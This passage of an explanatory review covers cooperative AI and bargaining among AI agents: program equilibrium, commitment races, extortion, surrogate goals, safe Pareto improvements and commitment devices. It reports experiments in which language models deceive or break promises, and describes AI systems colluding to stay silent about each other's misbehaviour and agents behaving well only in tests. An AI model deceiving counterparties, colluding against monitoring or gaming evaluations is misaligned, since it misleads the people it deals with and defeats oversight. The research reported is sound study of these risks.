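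Simulation can also help an extortionist, so an agent that is easy to inspect is easier to exploit as well as safer to do business with. Suppose a threat costs A 3 to make and brings in 5 if B's agent gives in. If A thinks there is a 50% chance of that, the threat brings in 2.5 on average, which is less than it costs, so A won't make it. But if A can simulate B's agent for less than 1, A comes out ahead on average by checking first and making the threat only when the agent would give in.

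### Partly visible code

Most agents will be partly readable. One firm may be able to send another firm's agent test questions, or may know only which company built the agent's model. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to these cases and found that such information doesn't help if each party can change what its program does without changing anything the other can observe. The only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. Test questions can fail in this way if an agent can distinguish a test from a real deal, because its owner can then have it behave well in tests and badly in real deals.

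They also calculated every equilibrium among eight small programs that could read each other fully. Some equilibria had full cooperation, some had full defection, and in one the programs cooperated with each other 11 times out of 18. In simulated populations where programs with higher payoffs became more common, every random starting mixture ended in full cooperation. This result depends on which programs compete, and in a larger set of ten, 97.5% of the starting mixtures reached full cooperation. Cooperation generally fell when programs knew less about each other, with short reversals where they knew very little.

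Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a warning, because they use mutual cooperation to represent collusion. Some safety methods rely on one AI system reporting another's misbehaviour. Two systems that can read each other's code could each stay silent on the condition that the other does too.

### Language models in program games

Until recently, people had to write the programs, and there were few experiments. In one, A. Hutter (2020) trained agents that could see each other's inner workings, and the agents did not settle on cooperation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models read and write the programs.

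They first tested whether models understand such code. Twelve models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, predicting 88.0% correctly when the strategies' names were hidden and 84.2% when every name in the code was scrambled. Reasoning step by step helped a lot, raising the accuracy of Mistral Small, a weaker model, from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Strategies that involve chance were harder to predict.

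In the earlier example with an uncertain commitment device, B needed to be only a little more than one third confident that the device worked. An accuracy of 88% is well above that threshold, but it was measured on strategies from a public library, whose programmers had little reason to mislead a reader of the code. A dishonest firm would have such a reason, so accuracy might be lower on its code.

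In the main experiment, two agents, both running the open model Kimi K2, wrote programs that played ten rounds against each other. They then read each other's code, saw the results and wrote new programs, repeating this ten times. Some agents were told only to maximise their own payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it helped. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a player gains 1 for picking up a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent picks up a coin of that player's colour.

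Agents of every type did best against the cooperative ones. The deceptive agents exploited cooperative opponents moderately but did not substantially outscore the agents they played. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which types would spread if agents copied the more successful types. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable.

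This is weaker support for program equilibrium than it may appear. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first of the ten matches and much less afterwards, when they relied on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple strategies that reciprocate cooperation, which work over repeated rounds even if nobody can read code. A single-round game would have been a cleaner test of whether readable code enables cooperation.

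In December 2025, Lin, Zhu and colleagues described a related method in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. An agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, is usually a neural network, which is of little use to another agent as an input, so the researchers wrote policies as ordinary code instead. A language model reads the opponent's code and revises its own agent's code, using payoffs and software test results as feedback. They report success in several coordination games and in a task where agents forage together on a grid. In such games the agents mostly want the same outcome, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method would stop an agent from breaking a promise.

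### Cooperating with a similar agent

An agent might receive a single number measuring how similar the two agents are, instead of the other agent's code. According to Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, a high enough number is a reason to cooperate. In the web-service example, the threshold was a 71% chance that both agents would make the same choice.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models reason this way. They told nine models that the other player was anywhere from 0% to 100% similar, in steps of ten, and recorded ten decisions at each step. With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. When given a similarity score, six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and they reached full cooperation between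 60% and 80%.

Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%, where the argument for cooperating is strongest.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest. They often treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and seldom mentioned the welfare of both players. GPT-5.4 mini tended to write that its choice could not affect the other player's, which is the same objection critics made to Hofstadter.

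Kundu and colleagues turned the cooperative reasoning into a definition of equilibrium. A party that considers changing its strategy assumes the other will make the same change with probability *b*. If *b* is 0, this is an ordinary equilibrium, and if *b* is 1, the parties must play the shared strategy that is best for both. With the web-service payoffs, mutual cooperation is stable when *b* is at least two thirds. Below that, a party would gain by defecting occasionally.

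Cooperation was much harder to get with more than two players, and for some models it fell when the score measured difference instead of similarity. Kundu and colleagues based the score on comparing models' answers to existing tests, in areas from moral dilemmas to science, and the choice of test had almost no effect. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were pure noise. When models judged for themselves how similar another model's reasoning was to their own, they consistently rated it very similar.

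That makes similarity a risky basis for trust, since a similarity score may not predict what the other agent will do. If a firm could feed a rival's agent an inflated score while its own agent ignored similarity and defected, it would get the payoff of 5. The program that accepts only exact copies is far too strict for most uses, but it cannot be cheated this way, because any program that defects against it is not a copy.

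## Threats and races to commit first, from 2019

When AI systems can read each other's code, their threats become as believable as their promises. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that this could make aggressive commitments more attractive. Since 2019, researchers have studied what happens when every party knows that binding itself first is an advantage, as it was for Schelling's house buyer, and can do so almost instantly.

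### The race

Kokotajlo (2019) named the problem in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to yield and yield to any threat they believe. Among such agents, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so the first to throw away the steering wheel wins.

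Suppose two agents have to divide 100. Each can either commit to demanding 70 or stay flexible. A flexible agent accepts the 30 that a committed one leaves, two flexible agents split evenly, and two committed agents get nothing.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **A commits to 70** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

If A commits first and B sees it, B accepts 30 rather than get nothing, and A gets 70. B would like to do the same to A, so each wants to commit first. If neither can see the other's choice in time, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 0.4. Committing then yields an average of 0.6 × 70 = 42, and staying flexible yields 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42, so neither agent gains by changing. Both commit in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases, and the deal collapses. Each agent would get 50 if neither committed, but that is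 not an equilibrium because either could get 70 by committing.

The loss grows quickly with the size of the demand. If the agents can bind themselves to demanding 60 instead of 70, each commits with probability 0.2, the deal collapses in 4% of cases and each expects 48. If they can bind themselves to demanding 90, each commits with probability 0.8, the deal collapses in 64% of cases and each expects 18.

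An agent yields if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, so being first depends on that knowledge and not strictly on timing. Kokotajlo worries that this rewards agents for committing before they have learned much or thought for long, when they are most likely to choose badly.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verification is slow, both may lock in their demands before either learns what the other has done. Each could plan to withdraw its demand on discovering a clash, but if B knows A will withdraw, B can hold firm and leave A with the smaller share. A therefore has a reason to make its own demand irrevocable. A compulsory waiting period before commitments take effect would reveal the clash in time, but someone would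 have to enforce it, and each side could still hold out until the last moment in the hope that the other would back down.

### Extortion

A threat here is a commitment to do something that hurts the other side and that the threatener would not otherwise want to do. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Once Bob has refused, the advertisements would cost Alice $100 and gain her nothing, so he might reasonably ignore her unless she has given the money to a program that buys the advertisements automatically when he refuses.

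Extortion is also a race to commit first, because Bob could bind his agent to refuse every threat. If Alice learns of this before she commits, she has no reason to make the threat. If she has already committed, Bob's refusal sets off the advertisements and both lose.

Kokotajlo expects the race to commit first to be a more serious problem among advanced AI systems than among people. People can rarely make lifelong commitments at will, but changing a program's code can commit it to something drastic, and the program can prove the commitment to others more easily. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, or may have little reason to care about their reputation. The point about reputation seems weak for an agent that a well-known firm runs in its own name, but it is much stronger for a criminal who can create a new agent for each victim.

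### Commitments that go off by mistake

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, is the best-known attempt to automate a threat. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. According to accounts published after the Cold War, Perimeter entered service in 1985 and the leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

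The officers were a safeguard against sensor errors. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Later laws on nuclear command also try to preserve this safeguard.

Perimeter was also a strange commitment device, because the Soviet government kept it secret, and a threat can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. Its defenders argue that it instead gave Soviet leaders less reason to launch hastily on an uncertain warning, because they could be sure that retaliation would follow an attack.

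The same trade-off applies to smaller commitments. Suppose a firm's agent is set to cut off any supplier that breaks a contract. The threat is worth 4 a year to the firm because it keeps suppliers honest, and cutting off an honest supplier by mistake costs 100. The commitment is worth having only if the chance of such a mistake is below 4% a year. Letting a person cancel the action reduces the risk but weakens the threat if suppliers expect that person to hesitate.

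### Disagreement about what is fair

A disagreement about what counts as an offence can trigger a commitment to retaliate, even when every sensor works. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs separately commit to punishing bullies. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. They meet years later and end up in all-out war.

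These are two standard rules for a fair division, and they can give different results. Suppose A and B share 100 hours of computer time, each hour is worth 1 to whoever uses it, and neither gets any hours without an agreement. A could use all 100 hours, but B could use at most 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If each side insists on the rule that favours it, their demands add up to about 117 hours.

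Stastny and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, define normative disagreement as a difference over the principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. They represent each principle by a welfare function, which scores how good an outcome is for the parties as a group. The problem arises in what they call asymmetric bargaining problems. If B could also use all 100 hours, the situation would be symmetric and both rules would give 50 each, leaving no disagreement. The problem also doesn't arise in simple social dilemmas, where the parties have one obvious cooperative outcome.

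More information would not settle the dispute over computer time, because A and B already agree on all the facts. Greater intelligence might not settle it either, since each side can understand the other's reasoning and still prefer its own rule. Stastny and colleagues compare this with disagreements about fairness that hinder international cooperation on climate policy. Human negotiators usually get past such disagreements because they can give way late in the negotiation, which an agent that has bound itself to one rule can't do.

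### Conditions on what the other side does

One possible remedy, based on program equilibrium, is for each agent to commit to an even split if the other has made the same commitment, and to demanding 70 otherwise. As before, though, the agents have to settle on the same conditional commitment.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) show in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* how commitments can go wrong even when programs can read each other perfectly. In their Scheduling Game, two AI assistants choose a time for their principals to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the principals don't meet and both get 0. Suppose each principal thinks the other has probably sent a program that asks for its own principal's favourite slot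 but gives way to an opponent that always insists. The best reply is a program that always insists on one's own favourite slot. Both principals send one and they never meet, because each chose the best reply to a mistaken belief about the other.

A different kind of condition helps when the obstacle is private information. In 2022 DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed agents that disclose a secret only to a program that has already committed to using it in an acceptable way. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, A did not know whether fighting would cost B 10 or 30, demanded 90 and accepted a 25% risk of a fight. Suppose B can prove its cost, but does so only if A's program has committed to demand no more than 65 from an opponent whose cost is 10. If B's cost is 10, it discloses this and gets 35 instead of 30. If B discloses nothing, A infers that the cost is 30 and demands 90, which B accepts.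 The two sides never fight, and A's expected payoff rises from 80 to 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 65 = 83.75.

The condition protects B when the facts that prove its strength could also help the opponent, as with Japan's war plan in 1904. The scheme works only for facts that B can prove. It doesn't help with the race to demand 70, in which neither side has any secrets.

### Safe Pareto improvements

An outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for changes to agents' instructions that are guaranteed to leave no principal worse off, however the agents then play. The principals don't have to agree on a fair division or predict what their agents would otherwise have done.

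The main example is the Demand Game, in which two countries want the same desert because it contains oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to act for it, much as a principal might appoint an AI agent. Each commission chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert.

| | B: army, demand | B: army, refrain | B: no army, demand | B: no army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
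| **A: army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A: no army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **A: no army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country does better with an army whatever the other side does, so both raise armies and only the four cells at the top left matter. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war that leaves each with −3.

The parliaments can instead tell both commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash of demands without armies as if it were as bad as war, at −3 each. To the commissions, the four cells at the bottom right then have the same payoffs as the four at the top left, so they should demand or refrain just as they would have with armies. But when both demand, each parliament actually gets 1 instead of −3. All the other outcomes are worth the same as before.

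The size of the gain depends on how often the commissions clash, but the parliaments don't need to know this to see that they can't lose. In the symmetric equilibrium, where each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4, war would break out in one case in 16. Each parliament's expected payoff would be 0.75 under the original instructions and 1 under the new ones.

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a careful calculator, but the second needs testing for language models, which often respond to how a situation is worded. The new instructions also have to be binding and conditional on each other, because a country that secretly kept its army would get 5 against an unarmed neighbour.

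An outsider cannot easily tell from a commission's behaviour whether it really treats a harmless clash as a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore studied safe Pareto improvements achieved through promises that others can check afterwards by observing the game. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions.

### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann proposed a related idea in 2017, in which Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal, an extra thing to care about whose loss does not hurt Bob. For instance, the agent might care exactly as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

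Suppose giving in costs Bob 40 and earns Alice 40, running the advertisements costs Alice 10 and Bob 60, and Bob's agent gives in half the time. Alice expects to gain 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 10 = 15 from either threat. Bob expects to lose 50 if she threatens to run the advertisements, but only 20 if she threatens to burn her money.

Bob still loses something, because a surrogate goal makes extortion less destructive without making it less profitable. He would lose nothing if he bound his agent never to give in and Alice found out in time. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses a general form of this objection, which Oesterheld has called a gap in the theoretical justification for safe Pareto improvements. Showing that a change is better for everyone than the default instructions doesn't explain why a principal would choose it over a quite different strategy. But the surrogate goal takes nothing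 from Alice, so it gives her no reason to commit before Bob can adopt it.

Alice is indifferent between the two threats in this example, so she might still choose the advertisements. Bob can make her prefer the threat to burn money by making his agent slightly more responsive to it. Alice also has to believe that the agent really cares about money being burned, since she would be foolish to threaten something it only pretended to value.

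Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can be given such a goal. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money. They wanted a model with the goal to give in to the threat to burn money as often as it had given in to the ordinary threat before it was given the goal. Each scenario also included a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model was supposed to ignore.

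Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked much better, and so did a method that splits the task into three prompts. In the first, the model checks whether the scenario contains a threat against the surrogate goal. In the second, it rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one. In the third, it sees only the rewritten scenario and makes a decision without the information that the real threat is harmless.

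The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuned models. With GPT-3.5, the method gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model often refused to rewrite threats.

These results show that the behaviour is achievable in a simple setting, where the agents could only give in or refuse, and with models that are now old. In early trials, even strong models often yielded to pointless threats. The researchers had to word their prompts so that the models would refuse those threats but sometimes yield to real ones. Nobody played Alice, so the experiment did not test whether a real extortionist would believe in the surrogate goal and redirect the threat.

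### Renegotiating after a clash

Agents can also keep their original demands and agree in advance on what to do if the demands clash. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' scheme, a program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their default programs. If that outcome is wasteful and the other program will also renegotiate, each proposes something better for both, and they adopt it if the proposals match. Two assistants that each insisted on their own slot could fall back on slot 3, and each principal would get 1 instead of 0. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version in which two sides agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

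The parties could quarrel over the fallback as they did over the original deal. To reduce this risk, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable fallbacks, which may depend on the set the other program names. The programs then pick an outcome from the overlap. An outcome is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. Under certain assumptions about beliefs, neither side does worse by accepting a fallback that gives each side the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the division of 100, that fallback is 30 each. They also prove that their assumptions cannot guarantee more than this.

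A fallback of 30 each is better than nothing after a clash, but it may also make clashes more common. If the agents kept committing to 70 with probability 0.4, the fallback would raise each one's expected payoff from 42 to 42 + 0.16 × 30 = 46.8. But the fallback also means an agent never loses by committing. Against a committed opponent it gets 30 whether it commits or gives way, and against a flexible opponent it gets 70 by committing instead of 50. If both always commit as a result, each gets 30, less than the 42 they could expect without the fallback.

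The Center compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It proposes that an agent take part only if the other side's demands are the same as they would have been had the agent refused. Some researchers want a stricter test, under which the demands must also match those the other side would have made had it known of the refusal in advance. For example, an AI might demand 60% whether or not its opponent takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that there would be no safety net. It would pass the first test but fail the stricter one. Both tests require an agent to verify what its opponent would have done in circumstances that never arose. The theory assumes that the agent can do this by reading code, which would be difficult if the opponent is a language model.

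The guarantee of 30 also depends on each side believing that others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The Center's agenda raises two doubts about this. An agent that never renegotiates might bargain harder against those that do, because it can recognise them. The published algorithm also offers its fallback too freely, so an opponent risks little by making tougher demands. The Center thinks a conditional offer would fix the second problem but has not yet confirmed this formally.

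Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found a way to avoid the waste while leaving a clash just as bad for the agents. The agents play a symbolic version of the game, for example by writing their moves on paper and revealing them together, and commit to dividing the real stakes according to the result. Beforehand, they sell an outsider a ticket that pays out when the result is wasteful. In the division of 100, the ticket would pay 100 if both agents wrote "70". The agents would then collect the real 100 and hand it to the ticket holder, leaving each agent with nothing, as in the original game.

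Since this leaves the incentives unchanged, each agent should still write "70" with probability 0.4. The ticket pays 100 in 16% of cases, so it is worth 16, and each agent receives half the price. Each now expects 42 + 8 = 50, the same as under mutual restraint. The scheme has conditions of its own:

- the agents make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash more likely;
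- the buyer cannot influence how they play;
- the price stays hidden until the game is over.

It therefore has to be in place before the race starts.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes. Safe Pareto improvements were considerably more common, and worth more, when agents could combine a symbolic game with payments to each other. But payments also tended to make it harder for the two sides to agree on which improvement to adopt, because there were more ways to divide the gains.

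### Whether capable agents would race

Kokotajlo considered the objection that an agent clever enough to bind itself would foresee the disaster and hold back. He replied that the agent would weigh the danger against the advantage of being early, which would push it to commit sooner than is good for the agents as a group. Another objection is that an agent persuaded by "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other hurried arguments, and so would be too foolish to do much harm. Kokotajlo hoped this was true but did not want to rely on it. He was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), is more dismissive.

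Racing to commit first helps an agent only if the other agent yields. If A and B are dividing 100 and A always demands 50, regardless of B's commitments, B gets nothing by binding itself to 70 and so has no reason to do it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a less rigid policy, in which A sometimes accepts an unfair offer, but not often enough for B to gain by making it. If A accepts 30 with a probability of 70%, B can expect 0.7 × 70 = 49 from demanding 70, slightly less than the 50 it could get by asking for an even split.

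This seems to work well against a simple attempt to take a larger share, provided B learns of A's policy before committing. It works less well when the two sides disagree about what is fair. In the dispute over computer time, if B regards 50 hours as its fair share, it would have to reject A's demand for 67 at least a quarter of the time, even though A thinks the demand is reasonable. That is much better than all-out conflict, but it still wastes a lot of computer time.

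Sceptics can also point out that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that they do happen, especially where no authority can prevent them, and that AI systems could make stronger commitments than people. The sceptics seem to have the better argument about commercial agents under working laws, but not about agents acting for rival states or criminals.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help. It is more concerned that people or early AI systems will accidentally rule them out, and it reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about them. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval, but this rule would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if it could no longer reach any human. The Center suggests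 an exception for that case and considers the added risk minimal. A developer might reasonably disagree, since an AI with bad goals could claim that the exception applied.

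## Making an AI agent's promise believable, from 2022

Program equilibria, surrogate goals and agreed fallbacks all require agents that can bind themselves and show others that they have. A language-model agent can't do this just by promising. Since 2022, researchers have examined what else could make its promises believable, and in 2026 several groups tested some of these ideas on language models.

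### Why an agent's word counts for little

Suppose a supplier's agent promises a buyer's agent delivery next month at today's price. The supplier's agent runs on a model whose behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and nobody can reliably tell from them whether it will keep the promise. The supplier can also rewrite the agent's instructions tomorrow, put a different model behind the same account, or abandon the agent and its promises and start another under a new name. The buyer's agent usually sees only messages, which don't show what system wrote them.

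These difficulties matter less when a court can hold a known firm to the deal, and readable code was supposed to make the court unnecessary. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) showed how far this theory was from practice. Over several talks, they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen when two copies of the same program played each other, if the program searched for a proof that its opponent would cooperate and cooperated only if it found one. About 95% wrongly guessed that both would defect. They argue that if designers can't foresee the result of a single game between two short programs, it makes little sense to assume that they have chosen those programs in equilibrium.

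The search also takes a lot of computation. In the simplest version, the program tries every possible string of text in alphabetical order, so the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A program that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second, but its designer would have to know roughly what to look for, and the proof changes with the details of both programs. Critch and colleagues guessed that two such programs could be made to cooperate on an ordinary computer, but left this as an open problem. Their program also defects against any opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse, however cooperative that opponent is. Most language models would presumably be too tangled.

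### How often models break promises

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often current models break a bare promise. They told each of nine models that it had publicly announced a move in a one-round game, listed what the other players had announced, and asked which move it would actually make. On average the models broke the promise in 56.6% of cases, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

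In one of the six games, five diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 to the diner and costs 2, and an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. If all five order the cheap dish, each gets 3. A diner who promised to do so but orders the expensive dish gets 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8 each. If all five order the expensive dish, each gets 2.

In another game, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half the players go, so a player who promised to stay at home can go without hurting anyone if there is still room. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense.

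The 56.6% figure probably overstates how often models would break promises of their own, because the experimenters assigned the announcements and told the models to maximise their payout. Shi and colleagues expect models that break assigned promises to also break their own, but that needs testing. They also had another model grade the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the majority of these explanations showed little or no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so this is weak evidence of what the models took into account.

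In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models make their own promises. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent privately wrote a plan, made a public announcement, heard the others' announcements and then chose its move. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. In groups that used a single model, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its promises in the diners' game but 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on the least effort anyone makes. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in that game but 61.9% in one where someone has to volunteer to accept a loss. Llama's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. Where the rates were highest, models had already privately planned to break more than 90% of the promises they broke.

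Honesty and cooperation also did not always go together. Llama agents dining together announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 each, nearly the most the group could get. When Claude and GPT-5.2 dined together, both began by promising the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round both truthfully announced the expensive dish, and each still earned 2.

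In mixed groups, one model could earn much less than the others. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others each earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while the others each earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments while the other two models treat them as talk. The payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in roughly 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude, so its choices did vary with the other models in the group. But this explanation fits the all-Llama groups less well, because agents there ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced the expensive one. The payoff gaps were much smaller in the other games.

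### Contracts, deposits and mediators

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes several ways to achieve cooperation in games like these: repeating the game or linking it to others, adding outside incentives that change the payoffs, and making conditional commitments binding. Contracts and deposits mostly work by adding outside incentives.

In the web-service example from the first section, a deposit of 3 made cooperating each agent's best choice. A contract could instead require an agent that floods the service to pay 3 to one that held back. This has the same effect and also compensates the victim. With the deposit, the victim still gets nothing unless the forfeited money goes to it.

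Both devices bind whoever would have to pay, and both require a trustworthy party to detect the breach. If the overseer catches only half of all defections, a deposit of 3 reduces the expected gain from flooding a cooperator to 3.5, which is still more than the 3 from cooperating, so the deposit would have to exceed 4. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, note that legal contracts leave cases out and are costly to enforce. With a deposit, nobody has to find the defaulter, because someone else already holds the money, but that person may steal it or judge a dispute wrongly.

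A mediator acts for the agents that delegate their choice to it. Suppose it publishes a plan to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for the one that delegates if only one does. If its counterpart delegates, an agent gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. If its counterpart doesn't delegate, delegating gives it the same payoff as defecting, so an agent never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

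The agents have to trust the mediator to follow its plan, and the mediator has to control everything the agents could do. An agent that delegates its main account and floods the service from a second one benefits from both the delegation and the flooding. Schlegel and Sun also cite work on auctions showing that the organiser may exploit what it learns from the participants, which would give a mediator a commitment problem of its own.

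### Repetition, reputation and identifiers

Repeated play, covered in the first section, deters an agent from breaking a promise only through the threat of later losses, so it fails if the agent can cheat and then leave.

Reputation extends the threat to partners the agent has not met yet. It requires accurate records and a way to attach them to the right party, such as an agent identifier, which is a lasting label that others can check. If identifiers are free and everyone cooperates with newcomers, an agent can defect, collect 5, and return under a new name to do it again, while an honest agent gets 3 each time. A fee above 2 for each new identifier would remove the gain, although honest newcomers would also have to pay it once. Another remedy is to distrust all newcomers, but this also penalizes honest ones.

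A record's usefulness also depends on what the identifier refers to. A record attached to one agent disappears when the principal deletes that agent, and a record attached to a model lumps together thousands of firms that use it with different instructions. A record attached to the principal is the hardest to escape, but someone has to verify who the principal is. Even then, a principal with many agents could have them trade with each other and report excellent service.

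### Secure hardware, smart contracts and forgetting

Some commitment devices help establish which system is running. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps the computer's owner from reading or altering what runs inside it. The hardware can also produce remote attestation, a signed proof that particular code is running there. A counterparty can check a fingerprint of the model's weights before it sends anything sensitive. According to Schlegel and Sun, a protected mode on Nvidia's Hopper chips slows language models by no more than about 7%.

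This would expose a supplier that swapped its model after making a deal, as long as the counterparty kept checking. It would expose changed instructions only if the attested code included the instructions and accepted no new ones from the principal. The counterparty also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory access patterns. Attestation identifies the model but doesn't predict what it will do, so a diner would gain little assurance from knowing that the other agent runs GPT-5.2.

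Cryptography can reduce the need for a single trusted party. Multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs, and a zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a claim without revealing anything else. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) considers such tools as a source of commitment power. It examines how realistic theorists' assumptions about that power are, and whether AI systems would still coordinate reliably given the security weaknesses of real commitment devices.

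A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. It can hold both agents' deposits and pay them out by fixed rules without a court. But it acts only on what reaches the blockchain, so although it can confirm a payment, someone still has to report whether the goods arrived or who flooded the service. An agent that submits a transaction also doesn't know in what order the network will process it, as Schlegel and Sun mention in passing. In a race to commit first, whoever controls that order could put its own commitment ahead. Nobody can correct a mistake in a program that can't be altered.

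*Conditional Recall* develops the idea of an agent that binds itself to forget. It addresses an old problem in selling information: the buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but has no need to pay after seeing it. Suppose an invention has a 50% chance of working and would then be worth 100 to a buyer. Without seeing it, the buyer will pay at most 50. An inventor who knows that it works and could earn 60 elsewhere will refuse, so the only sellers left are those whose inventions don't work. If the buyer's agent can inspect the invention inside secure hardware and erase everything it learned unless it buys, the two can trade at 80 and both gain.

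Schlegel and Sun also describe an auctioneer that provably forgets the losing bids, so it can't exploit them later, and negotiators that forget earlier offers, so they have less reason to hold out for the sake of a tough reputation. The promise covers only what happens inside the hardware, so it fails if the agent has kept a copy elsewhere. The agent's later actions can also reveal information, since a refusal to buy suggests that the invention doesn't work.

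### Four devices compared

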